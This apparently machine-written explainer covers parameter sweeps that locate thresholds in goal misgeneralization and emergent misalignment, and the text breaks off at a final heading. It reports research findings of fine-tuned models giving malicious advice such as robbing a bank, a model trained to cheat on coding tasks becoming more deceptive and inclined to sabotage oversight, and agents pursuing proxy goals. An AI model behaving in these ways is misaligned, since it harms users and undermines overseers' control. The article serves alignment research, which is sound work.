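# Designing parameter sweeps that locate thresholds in alignment failures

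## What a threshold sweep is

A parameter sweep is a series of experiments in which researchers repeat one procedure while changing one or more of its settings. In machine learning, the procedure is usually training a model, and the settings include the learning rate, the size of the network and the make-up of the training data. A threshold sweep is designed to find the value of a setting at which the model's behaviour changes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, use such sweeps to study failures that appear only past a certain point. For example, a language model may behave normally after training on data with a few bad examples but misbehave widely after training on data with many. A game-playing agent may learn the wrong objective unless enough of its training levels penalize that objective. Each measurement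 requires training a model at least once, so researchers can't test every value.

### A sweep in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

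The agents became good at this. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Apparently they had learned "move right" rather than "get the coin", two goals that training had never distinguished. The researchers also made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which is evidence against a third possible goal, "move to the wall". In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tried a coin that the agent could not see. The agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so it had probably been running into its coins by accident.

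Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of its training levels, and found that 2% was enough to improve the results greatly. This series is a sweep. A *run* is one complete training of one agent. The run's *configuration* is the full list of its settings, from the learning rate to the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. Its *seed* is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the levels. The *control variable* is the quantity the researcher varies to look for a threshold, here the share of levels with a randomly placed coin.

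A threshold sweep needs a control variable whose values have an order, and many sweeps vary something that has none. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents that differed in which coloured shapes they had learned to seek, and in what sequence. They found that goals from early training can persist through later training. But a red cross and a black diamond have no order, so there is no value between them that could be a threshold.

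### Two kinds of failure

The CoinRun failure is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that freezes or blunders into an enemy when the coin moves has also failed, but this isn't goal misgeneralization because the agent has lost its capability. Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent is optimizing some reward and one in which it is a device with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward in the new environment is low and its path is, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

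The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, but training lacked coverage. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why this might produce a threshold. It calls a training environment a *distinguishing level* if pursuing the wrong goal (the proxy goal) can score worse there than pursuing the intended one. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the proxy goal has an average score at most α below the best possible, because it does perfectly well on the other levels. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If any agent within ε of the optimum is acceptable, then an agent with the wrong goal is acceptable when α is no larger than ε. The theorem establishes only that failure is possible below ε, not that it will happen, and nobody can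 look up ε for a real training process, which is a reason to measure where failure occurs.

The other failure, *emergent misalignment*, occurs when fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized data set) on a narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and got malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect has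 since appeared in many models, and Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied it in four whose weights are public. It does not affect every answer, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

For a developer, the threshold is the amount of bad data, or the thinness of coverage, that a training process tolerates. Wang and colleagues wanted to estimate how much of a data set somebody must verify as correct, so they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect ones in varying proportions. With health advice, 25% incorrect answers sufficed for mild misalignment, while with code it took 75%. Those figures imply very different amounts of checking, and Wang and colleagues warn that neither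 is a safe lower limit, since other work has corrupted models with much smaller fractions. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) studied the same question in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, testing five proportions in four subject areas with three seeds each. The paper's statements about the effect of 10 to 25% incorrect data contradict one another, which limits its use for locating the threshold. For coverage, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a standard training method needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of their maze tasks and about 1% in the third.

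### The response curve

Suppose a researcher could train a model hundreds of times at one value x of the control variable, with a new seed each time, and record how often it fails. Repeating this at every x would give the *response curve*, the failure rate expected across seeds as a function of the control variable. A common way to describe such a curve is the logistic function:

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − θ)/s))

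Here θ is the *threshold*. At x = θ the exponent is zero, so p is exactly 1/2. The parameter s sets the *transition width*, or how far x must move for failure to go from rare to common. The failure rate is 73% at x = θ + s and 27% at x = θ − s. To raise it from 10% to 90%, x must increase by about 4.4s. As s shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches a step.

In an invented example, x is the percentage of harmful examples in the training data, θ is 40 and s is 5. About 2 runs in 100 fail at 20% harmful data, 12 in 100 at 30%, and 88 in 100 at 50%. The failure rate rises from 10% to 90% between 29% and 51% harmful data. If s were 1, the same rise would occur between about 38% and 42%, and "the threshold is 40%" would be a nearly complete description of the result.

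In CoinRun the failure becomes rarer as x rises, because x there counts the helpful levels. The formula then needs a change of sign:

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp((x − θ)/s))

Nothing else changes, and θ and s keep their meanings.

No theory of training implies that the curve has this shape. It is appealing because it has only two parameters, and both are easy to interpret. Using it also means assuming that the failure rate rises from 0 to 1. That is a strong assumption for emergent misalignment if "failure rate" means the share of a model's answers that are bad, because a badly misaligned model can still give harmless answers to most questions.

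### How this differs from tuning

People who train models often search over settings, and they have good tools for it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, defines a hyperparameter as anything one can control to affect learning. The usual procedure it describes is to train with various hyperparameters, measure each result on held-out data and keep the best. More elaborate methods also look for the best settings. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), the dominant approach treats training as a black box and searches for the settings with the highest expected performance.

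A tool built for tuning can be nearly useless for finding a threshold. If a tuning method has ten runs to find the percentage of harmful data that minimizes misalignment, it will move towards clean data after a few runs and stay there. That is the right answer to the tuning problem, but the threshold could still be almost anywhere. A threshold search needs both failing and passing runs, because each kind bounds the threshold from only one side. Runs far from the threshold on either side add little once their outcome is predictable.

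A small error in locating a threshold can also do more harm than a small error in locating the best setting. Performance is often fairly flat around the best setting, so a near miss there matters little, but the response curve is steepest at the threshold. In the invented case above, someone who places the threshold 5 points too high and trains right up to it gets failures in 73% of runs instead of 50%.

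Statisticians and engineers have long treated the two searches as separate problems. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) contrasts Bayesian optimization, which looks for the highest or lowest point of an unknown function, with level set estimation, which looks for all the inputs where the function exceeds a given value. *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Nichol and colleagues, 2005) presents ways to choose each new measurement to trace the boundary where a function crosses a threshold, and applies them to cosmology.

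### Two sources of chance

A researcher never sees the response curve itself, only scores from a handful of runs, and chance enters those scores at two points.

*Seed variance* is the variation in outcome between runs that differ only in their seed. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) attributes it to random initial weights and noise in the optimization. The effect can be large in goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues point out that when two goals both do well in training, the random initialization can help determine which one the model ends up with. Language models also show large differences between seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models were significantly more misaligned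 than their secure-code copies with both seeds, and three more were with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in alignment score on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.99 with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (highly significant), so a study using only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which seed it used.

The other is *evaluation noise*, the variation in a run's measured score that comes from testing on only a sample of prompts or episodes. If an agent fails in half of all possible test levels and the researcher tries it on 100 of them, the measured rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 answers per model, three for each of 240 prompts, so some of the gap between Llama's two seeds may be evaluation noise. A researcher can reduce this noise by testing on more prompts, which usually takes little compute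 compared with training. Seed variance takes more compute to reduce because the only way to average it out is to train again.

A single run close to the threshold can be badly misleading. In the invented example, a run with 35% harmful data fails about one time in four, even though 35% is below the threshold. A researcher who saw one run fail there might well conclude that the threshold was below 35%.

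### An early bracket

Narrowing down a threshold requires a *bracket*, which is a pair of tested values, one on each side of the threshold, with nothing tested between them. An early experiment on goal misgeneralization contains one. Shah and colleagues built a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

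One sweep varied the length of training episodes in a game where agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and all of them were tested on episodes of 200. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept picking up shields after the monsters were gone, and they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

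With episode length as the control variable, the bracket runs from 25 to 100 steps, and the curve falls as episode length increases. A factor of four is wide, but Shah and colleagues wanted to show that the failure exists and had no particular reason to locate the threshold. The agents trained on 200-step episodes provide a standard of good behaviour for comparison, but they don't narrow the bracket.

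Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds at each length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. This gives fairly steady averages, but discarding the extremes hides some of the seed variance. The lower end of the range is less certain. Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents in the middle of a spectrum between agents with the intended goal and agents that always prefer shields, so whether 25 steps is on the failing side depends on how strong a preference for shields counts as a failure.

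## What to measure, and what counts as crossing the threshold

To measure the failure rate of each model trained in a sweep, researchers must choose which questions to ask it, how to judge whether an answer is bad, and how much bad behaviour counts as failure. Each choice can move the threshold, sometimes across most of the range tested.

### Behaviour and internal features

OpenAI's experiment with mixed data gave very different results depending on whether one measured what the models wrote or what happened inside them. In both the insecure-code series and the series with subtly wrong health advice, Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Merely wishing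 for more power did not count. The figures of 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code come from this measure.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then artificially strengthened or weakened each one to see its effect. Strengthening one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In both series, its activity had risen substantially at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

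The 5% figure is no more accurate than the 25% or the 75%, because feature activity has no natural level that counts as failure, and the models trained on 5% incorrect data gave no misaligned answers in the test. Still, there is some reason to treat the feature as a warning. Wang and colleagues also studied a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same 44 questions. The feature was more active in that model too, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

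A small exploratory test in 2026 found a similar gap in two open models, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. The training data mixed bad medical advice with good advice, at doses of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100%. The internal measure was the angle between a model's activations and those of a model trained only on good advice. A 5% dose produced 28% of the full-dose shift, and a 10% dose 45%. Language-model judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the 100% dose, or at 50% after an automated search for more revealing questions. The internal measure has no visible threshold, because it rises fastest at the lowest doses. The test ran on a minimal compute budget and covered one kind of bad data, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

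### Four definitions of crossing

Even after a researcher has chosen an outcome, "the threshold" can mean at least four things. The invented curve used earlier, with θ at 40% harmful data and s at 5, can serve as an example.

The *50% crossing* is θ itself. A researcher who cares about some other failure rate q can find where a logistic curve reaches it from

x = θ + s ln(q/(1 − q))

which puts the 10% crossing at 29% harmful data. A curve that levels off below q never crosses it, which can easily happen when the outcome is the share of bad answers.

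The *first detectable departure from baseline* is the lowest tested value at which failures exceed those of a control group by more than chance would explain. It depends on the number of runs at each value. Suppose models trained on clean data never fail, so a single failure is enough to show a departure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows where that chance reaches 80% on the invented curve.

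| Runs at each value | Failure rate needed | Harmful data at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.5% | 35% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 28% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19% |

The curve is the same in every row, but the apparent onset falls from 35% to 19% as the number of runs grows. Wang and colleagues' figures of 25% and 75% are closest to this definition, since they are the mixtures at which mild misalignment showed up. Both figures might well have been lower with more questions or more seeds.

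The *steepest point* is where the failure rate changes fastest. On a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1, it coincides with the 50% crossing. If the rate instead starts at a floor a and levels off at a ceiling b, the curve becomes

p(x) = a + (b − a)/(1 + exp(−(x − θ)/s))

and the steepest point is still θ, where the rate is halfway between a and b. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 30%, the steepest point is at 40% harmful data and a failure rate of 15%, and there is no 50% crossing. This makes the steepest point useful when failures never become common. Its drawback is that a developer who can tolerate 1% bad answers learns little from it.

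The *onset within a single run* is the point in training when a model starts to misbehave. The control variable is the number of training steps. Measuring the onset takes only one training run, because researchers can save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few steps and test them all. The onset shows how long a model can train on a given data set before it goes wrong, but researchers need a sweep over mixtures to learn which data sets leave it misaligned at the end of training.

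### The questions asked

The evaluation set can determine whether a sweep finds a threshold. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. They asked each model the eight standard questions from the original emergent misalignment study, 100 times each, using three seeds for most mixtures. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

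They then repeated the questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. At 20% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%. Apparently the models had learned to give misaligned answers in contexts that resembled the bad part of their training data. Similarly, when 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions normally but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

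A sweep with the standard questions would find almost no misalignment up to 90% insecure code, while one with the Python instruction would find substantial misalignment at 20%. The result also depends on what rate of misaligned answers counts as crossing the threshold. With the Python instruction, GPT-4o's rate rose only from 22.3% at 20% insecure code to 25.0% at 90%. If the cutoff is 20% misaligned answers, the threshold is at or below 20% insecure code, but if the cutoff is 30%, GPT-4o does not reach it anywhere up to 90%.

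The overall rate rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at several of these mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and trough did not overlap. A curve that rises and then falls can cross the same level twice, in which case a single number can't describe the threshold.

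A standard question set can also miss some kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in 104 combinations of model and training set. The score on the eight standard questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average size of the change. But among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Finding the threshold for deception or discrimination therefore requires measuring that behaviour directly.

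### Judges and cutoffs

Most studies of emergent misalignment have a language model score each answer for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The choice of alignment cutoff can move the threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average score falls in a straight line from 90 with clean data to 30 with entirely harmful data, and individual scores follow a bell curve around that average. Half the answers fall below the cutoff when the average reaches it. This happens at 100% harmful data with a cutoff of 30, at 83% with a cutoff of 40, and at 67% with a cutoff of 50, even though the answers are the same. The effect would be much smaller if nearly every answer scored close to 0 or 100, because few answers would fall between the cutoffs.

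Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested a range of cutoffs on four open models. They fine-tuned the models on data that was harmless in its own context, such as advice on selecting farm animals by sex, and then asked about related matters where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as fairness at work. Their judge's scale was reversed, with high scores for misaligned answers, and they counted scores of 70 or more as misaligned. When they varied this cutoff from 50 to 90, the misalignment rates changed, but the pattern of higher rates after fine-tuning held across models and subjects. Similarly, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which used 509,453 scored answers, the direction of change stayed the same in over 96% of runs when the cutoff varied from 20 to 40.

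These checks are reassuring about whether a training procedure makes a model better or worse, but much less so about thresholds, which depend on the rates themselves. After Bakman and colleagues' fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of the questions on gender equality. A stricter cutoff can only lower that figure, and a drop of just over one percentage point would put the model below a 50% threshold.

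The choice of judge causes the same problem. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical answers with different judges and different rules for a score exactly on the cutoff. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so the same answers could put a model above or below a 10% level. Judges whose scores correlate closely can still produce different rates. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), alignment scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a correlation of about 0.95, yet Gemini flagged fewer answers as misaligned. A judge that is consistently a little more lenient than another can correlate highly with it and still score fewer answers below a fixed cutoff.

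The coherence cutoff can even make a failure seem to go away. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that added a misalignment-related direction to a model's internal activity at increasing strength. The measured misalignment rate rose and then fell, because an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and most answers had become garbled. At the strength where the rate fell, only 4.7% of answers were still coherent, but 87.4% of those were misaligned. Fine-tuned models in the same work stayed fully coherent, so the problem does not arise in every sweep. It could arise in some, since Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, by 26.5 percentage points on average. Plotting the coherent share next to the failure rate would reveal the problem.

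### Can a metric create a sharp transition?

In the invented example with the straight-line decline, a cutoff of 30 would give failure rates of about 1% at 40% harmful data, 5% at 60%, 21% at 80% and 50% at 100%. The model gets steadily worse from the start, but these rates make the decline seem to begin late and then accelerate.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made a general argument of this kind. They were writing about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger, such as adding long numbers. Suppose that the model's average error on each token (a word fragment or digit) falls smoothly with the number of parameters N. Then the probability of getting one token right also rises smoothly:

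p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

If the researcher gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are roughly independent, accuracy is about p(N)^L, where p(N) is the probability of getting each token right. For a five-digit answer, per-token probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% become accuracies of 3%, 17% and 59%. The point where accuracy crosses 50% also moves, from p = 50% for a one-digit answer to p = 87% for a five-digit one.

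Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using arithmetic tasks and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models that had seemed unable to do the task performed better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities. They also chose metrics that made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported this effect.

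Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigns to the correct choice. Performance still rose sharply only once the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their seed could fall into two separate groups, good and bad, and that the groups remained under a continuous measure of error. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks in which none showed the classic sharp transition.

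A metric can evidently create a sharp transition, but some transitions remain when the metric changes, so each case needs its own check. In a sweep, this takes little extra work because the researcher already has the judge's raw scores and can plot their average next to the failure rate. If the average declines steadily while the failure rate jumps, the position of the jump mostly reflects the cutoff. The jump may still be worth reporting, because a developer can have good reason to worry about answers that score below 30 and care little about a drop from 90 to 70. But it would be a mistake to infer that something abrupt happened inside the model.

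### Looking for the largest change in output

Physicists have a similar problem when they study phase transitions such as boiling. They usually look for an *order parameter*, a single quantity that shows which phase a system is in. Density works for boiling because it drops suddenly when liquid becomes gas. Finding a good order parameter takes intuition and prior knowledge, and a misalignment rate based on a judge's ratings is a rather crude attempt at one.

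Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that does without an order parameter. It looks for the point where a model's output as a whole changes most:

1. Choose evenly spaced values of the control variable and sample many outputs at each.
2. For every midpoint between neighbouring values, pool the outputs from a few values on its left and from equally many on its right.
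3. Compute how much the two pools differ.
4. Treat each midpoint where the difference peaks as a candidate transition.

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |P_left(x) − P_right(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. D is 0 if both sides produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no texts in common. Nobody can list all possible texts, so the researchers estimate such measures from sampled texts and the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

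In one test, models were asked whether the statement "T is larger than 42" was true for different values of T. The output of Mistral's chat model changed sharply around 42, as it should for a model that can compare numbers, while models without chat training showed no such change. In another test, where the prompt was just a number, the output of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, changed sharply between 2020 and 2021, probably because their software encodes numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two.

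The Pythia result shows the method's main weakness for alignment work, which is that the largest change in output may have nothing to do with failure. In a sweep over harmful data, it might be a change in the length or format of answers. Such a sweep also takes a lot of compute. Arnold and colleagues varied prompts, sampling settings and the checkpoint tested, so they did not have to train a new model for each value. A sweep over data mixtures needs at least one training run per value, and models trained with different seeds will write somewhat differently even if the mixture has no effect. A researcher would need several seeds per value to know how high a peak must be to be more than seed variation.

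D can still serve as a check on a judge. If a judge sorts answers into good and bad, the share of bad answers can differ between the two pools by at most D. So if D is small across a supposed threshold, the failure rate cannot have changed much there, and an apparent jump must come from noise or inconsistent judging.

### Onset within a run

Measuring when misalignment starts during training is attractive because a single run supplies the whole curve. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition to misalignment during training, with a matching change in the model's weights. In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce and extend that result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. Throughout training, they tested checkpoints on the eight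 standard questions.

Misalignment rose quickly during the first round of risky advice. As few as 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse it, and the model stayed aligned even through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

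A sweep over mixtures can have the same problem. If the good examples are longer than the bad ones, raising the share of bad examples also raises the share of short ones, so the sweep changes two variables at once and either could cause the threshold it finds.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an early signal in the weights. They measured how sharply the path of the weights turned at each step by comparing the change over the previous five steps with the change over the next five. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not line up with the rise in misalignment, and later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the training updates was no more reliable. Researchers therefore can't yet do less testing by watching the weights for a sudden turn. These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding about the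 toxic persona feature, which came from measuring internal activity in finished models trained on different mixtures.

### What to fix before the first run

The *outcome* includes the behaviour, the judge, the cutoff and the treatment of incoherent answers. Every answer and raw score is worth saving, since scoring again takes much less work than training again. But the main rule should be written down beforehand, because someone who tries several cutoffs after seeing the results can easily settle on the one with the sharpest transition. *Correct, Don't Delete* gives an example of a rule set in advance for changing judges. The new judge had to correlate with the old one at 0.9 or better, and every comparison in the first batch of experiments had to keep its direction in all seeds.

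The *level* has to be higher than what harmless training produces. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which involve no harmful advice at all, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. With a level of 5%, an odd taste in art would be an alignment failure. Some behaviours have the opposite problem of a high starting point. Domingues and colleagues found deception rates of 46% to 70% before any fine-tuning, so some models were past the 50% mark from the beginning. They therefore express each change as a fraction of the room left for it to get worse:

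Δ = (r_after − r_before)/(1 − r_before)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives Δ = 0.5. For language models, the researcher must also choose whether the response curve shows the average share of misaligned answers or the share of runs that fail. The second option needs a rule for when a run counts as failed, such as when more than 10% of its answers are misaligned.

The *control condition* should differ from the harmful one only in the harm. Domingues and colleagues paired twelve of their thirteen harmful data sets with a control that had the same prompts but good answers, and trained models on both with the same settings and seed. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code copies served the same purpose. Rao and colleagues' experience suggests matching the length of the answers too. A sweep should also test general ability, because a model can give bad answers just from having become less competent. Domingues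 and colleagues flagged any model whose ability scores had dropped by more than five percentage points while its misalignment rose.

The *evaluation set* should be the same for every run and should exclude the subject of the training data. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, it has learned its task, but emergent misalignment is broader than that. Questions on other subjects can still contain cues from training, such as Dubiński and colleagues' Python instruction. A practical approach is to ask each question with and without such a cue, and to estimate a separate threshold for each version.

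## Choosing the axis, the scale and the range

After defining failure, a researcher has to choose which quantity to vary and at which values to train models. These choices can determine what the sweep finds. For example, a sweep at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on would have shown no difference between the three maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, although the threshold was about ten times lower in one of them.

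### Spacing values by ratio

Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.001% (one in 100,000) and 10%. Equal distances represent equal differences on a *linear* scale and equal ratios on a *logarithmic* scale, so on a logarithmic scale the step from 0.001% to 0.01% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%.

A researcher who picks values at random can draw them uniformly from the range, which corresponds to the linear scale. The alternative is a *log-uniform* draw. To make one, the researcher draws a number u uniformly between −5 and −1 and trains at

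x = 10^u

where x is the share as a decimal, from 0.00001 to 0.1. The two methods put the runs in very different places:

| Part of the range | Uniform draws | Log-uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.09% | 25% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 9% | 25% |
| 1% to 10% | 90% | 25% |

Out of 20 uniform draws, about 18 would land above 1%, and there is an 82% chance that none would land below 0.1%. If the threshold were at 0.05%, such a sweep would probably miss it. The same applies to regular grids. A logarithmic grid multiplies each value by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

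A researcher who spaces runs log-uniformly is assuming that every factor of ten is equally likely to contain the threshold. That is sensible when its order of magnitude is unknown. But a researcher with good reason to expect a threshold near 5% would waste three quarters of the runs, which would all fall below 1%.

The response curve needs a matching change. With ln x and ln θ in place of x and θ, the falling logistic curve becomes

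p(x) = 1/(1 + exp((ln x − ln θ)/s)) = 1/(1 + (x/θ)^(1/s))

and the transition width is now a ratio. If θ is 5% and s is 0.5, the failure rate is 90% at 1.7% and 10% at 15%, a factor of three on either side. The same curve looks lopsided on a linear axis, since half of that fall takes 3.3 percentage points and the other half takes 10. A logistic curve in x itself is symmetrical, so it would fit these data badly.

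### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their sweep on a logarithmic scale. In their three games, a mouse moves through a 13 by 13 maze with randomly placed walls. For each game they wrote one program that generates ordinary levels, where the proxy goal leads to roughly the same behaviour as the intended goal, and another that generates mostly distinguishing levels. The control variable α is the share of training levels that come from the second program.

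In Cheese in the Corner, every ordinary level has the cheese in the top-left corner, so an agent may learn to go to the corner. Distinguishing levels put the cheese in a random place. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary levels have the cheese and a dish in the same place, while distinguishing levels usually have them apart. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either. Keys and Chests rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

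The researchers trained agents at nine values of α, two per factor of ten (0.001%, 0.003%, 0.01% and so on up to 10%), and added 0% and 100% as baselines. They tested every finished agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They also checked scores on ordinary levels and on the proxy goal, which showed that the failing agents were still capable but pursuing the wrong goal.

| Game | Proxy goal | Seeds | Training steps | Standard training succeeds from about |
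|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | 8 | 200 million | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | 3 | 200 million | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 5 | 400 million | 10% |

If these figures are the lowest values at which standard training succeeded, the brackets run from 3% to 10% in two games and from 0.3% to 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Each spans a factor of about three, which is as narrow as a sweep with two values per factor of ten allows.

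The values below 0.3% seem to add little for standard training, which failed at nearly all of them, but the sweep also covered four *adversarial* methods. These look for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below the best possible. The four methods combine two algorithms with two ways of estimating regret. One algorithm stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, and the other also makes edited copies of them. The estimates use either the best score seen so far on a level or an exact solution of the maze.

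In Cheese in the Corner, all four adversarial methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower values. The strongest combination, editing plus exact solutions, did very well at every positive α in all three games, so the sweep shows only that its threshold is at most 0.001%. When the edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, the agents learned the intended goal even at 0%, so this combination had no threshold. Editing with the rougher regret estimate, however, did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests.

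For the adversarial methods, α is the share of distinguishing levels available, but the agent usually trains on a larger share, which the researchers also recorded. Plotting test scores against the share the agent trained on would be one way to check whether the methods have different thresholds or reach the same threshold at different values of α.

The whole comparison took 880 runs (eleven values, five methods and sixteen seeds across the three games) and about 1,200 hours on a single graphics processor. Few researchers could do that many runs with a large language model, but each run here took less than two hours.

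### Why the theorem doesn't give the location

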